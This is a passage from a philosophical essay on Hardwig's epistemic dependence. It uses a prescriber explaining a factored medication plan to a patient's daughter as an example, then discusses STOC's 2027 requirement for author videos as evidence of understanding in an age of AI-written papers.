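The daughter is also a layperson, and Hardwig's argument limits what she can reasonably expect. She can raise objections, but he thinks that only someone with the expert's training can judge how good they are. She probably has no use for a lecture on liver enzymes. She does need to know which symptoms to watch for, and she may want to know whether anyone has considered her father's wishes. How much a prescriber can tell her depends on how the hospital reached the verdict:

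| What the daughter asks | A prescriber with ten reports of "acceptable" | A prescriber who made all 41 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Why does he take a blood thinner? | A pharmacist found it acceptable | He has an irregular heartbeat, which it suits |
| What would you stop first if his kidneys got worse? | She would have to ask the pharmacists | She can compare the four relevant checks, once she sees which they are |
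| Do the medicines affect one another? | No report covers this | No check covers this, but she may know from her training |
| Why accept more risk of bleeding for less risk of stroke? | No report weighs the two | No check weighs the two, but she may have done so herself |
| Why do you trust this way of planning? | Very few earlier plans turned out badly | The same, and she has seen how it works |

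A prescriber who has only reports can answer the question about trust well, which is enough for many purposes. Hardwig's argument supports her in this, and also allows her to pass on a pharmacist's explanation of the blood thinner if she asks for one.

Hardwig's argument gives the prescriber less help with the choice between bleeding and stroke, because he restricts it to claims for which there is evidence. Studies can show how much a blood thinner changes each risk, but not how much this man would mind being disabled by a stroke. If he has told the prescriber that he would accept a serious bleed to avoid that, she can give his daughter the reason for the choice, assuming he doesn't mind his daughter knowing. If nobody has asked him, trusting pharmacists won't give the prescriber that reason, however justified her trust is.

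Someone can therefore answer responsibly for relying on a factored task while understanding little of its result. This counts against the general form of the converse of premise 4. But to explain why this plan suits this patient and answer the daughter's further questions, the prescriber needs much of the understanding that the converse requires.

### Twenty to thirty minutes on video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission for 2027 to include a video in which at least one author explains the paper, as evidence that someone understands the whole of it. The programme committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee worried about being flooded with papers and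 about speakers who couldn't answer basic questions on their own results. It calls the new rules experiments.

STOC separates responsibility from understanding. Under its call for papers, all authors must be human and are fully responsible for the contents, but only one has to appear in the video. This is close to the tracing condition, since one person shows some understanding of the work and is also responsible for it. In a paper with five authors, the other four may be relying on the speaker as Hardwig's physicists relied on one another.

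STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20 to 30 minute video on the problem, its context, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, but a human author must present it and be visible. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, and they mainly judge the written paper, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

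A good talk is useful evidence that the speaker can explain the result in their own words, which is one of the four tests of understanding. Someone who had only typed a few prompts would have to learn a good deal about the proof to talk about it sensibly for half an hour. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), also expects the extra work to discourage people from generating papers this way. He thinks reviewers could probably tell if an author were reading a script written by AI.

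The test also takes fairly little time. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. Watching every video once, at 25 minutes each, would take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members.

But a recording can't show how the speaker would respond to an unexpected question. An author who has memorised a good explanation may not know what would happen to the theorem without one of its assumptions, or whether the method would work on a similar problem. A few minutes of live questions would test this much better. Speaking skill can also distort the result. Fortnow worries that reviewers who judge the video will disadvantage non-native English speakers and be influenced by unconscious bias.

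The video also cannot show that the proof is correct, since a speaker can clearly explain a flawed argument. Half an hour is too short to go through every line of a long proof, and STOC asks for the key ideas instead. An author could give an excellent talk without having checked most of the steps, and someone who had checked and endorsed every step might still have very little to say.
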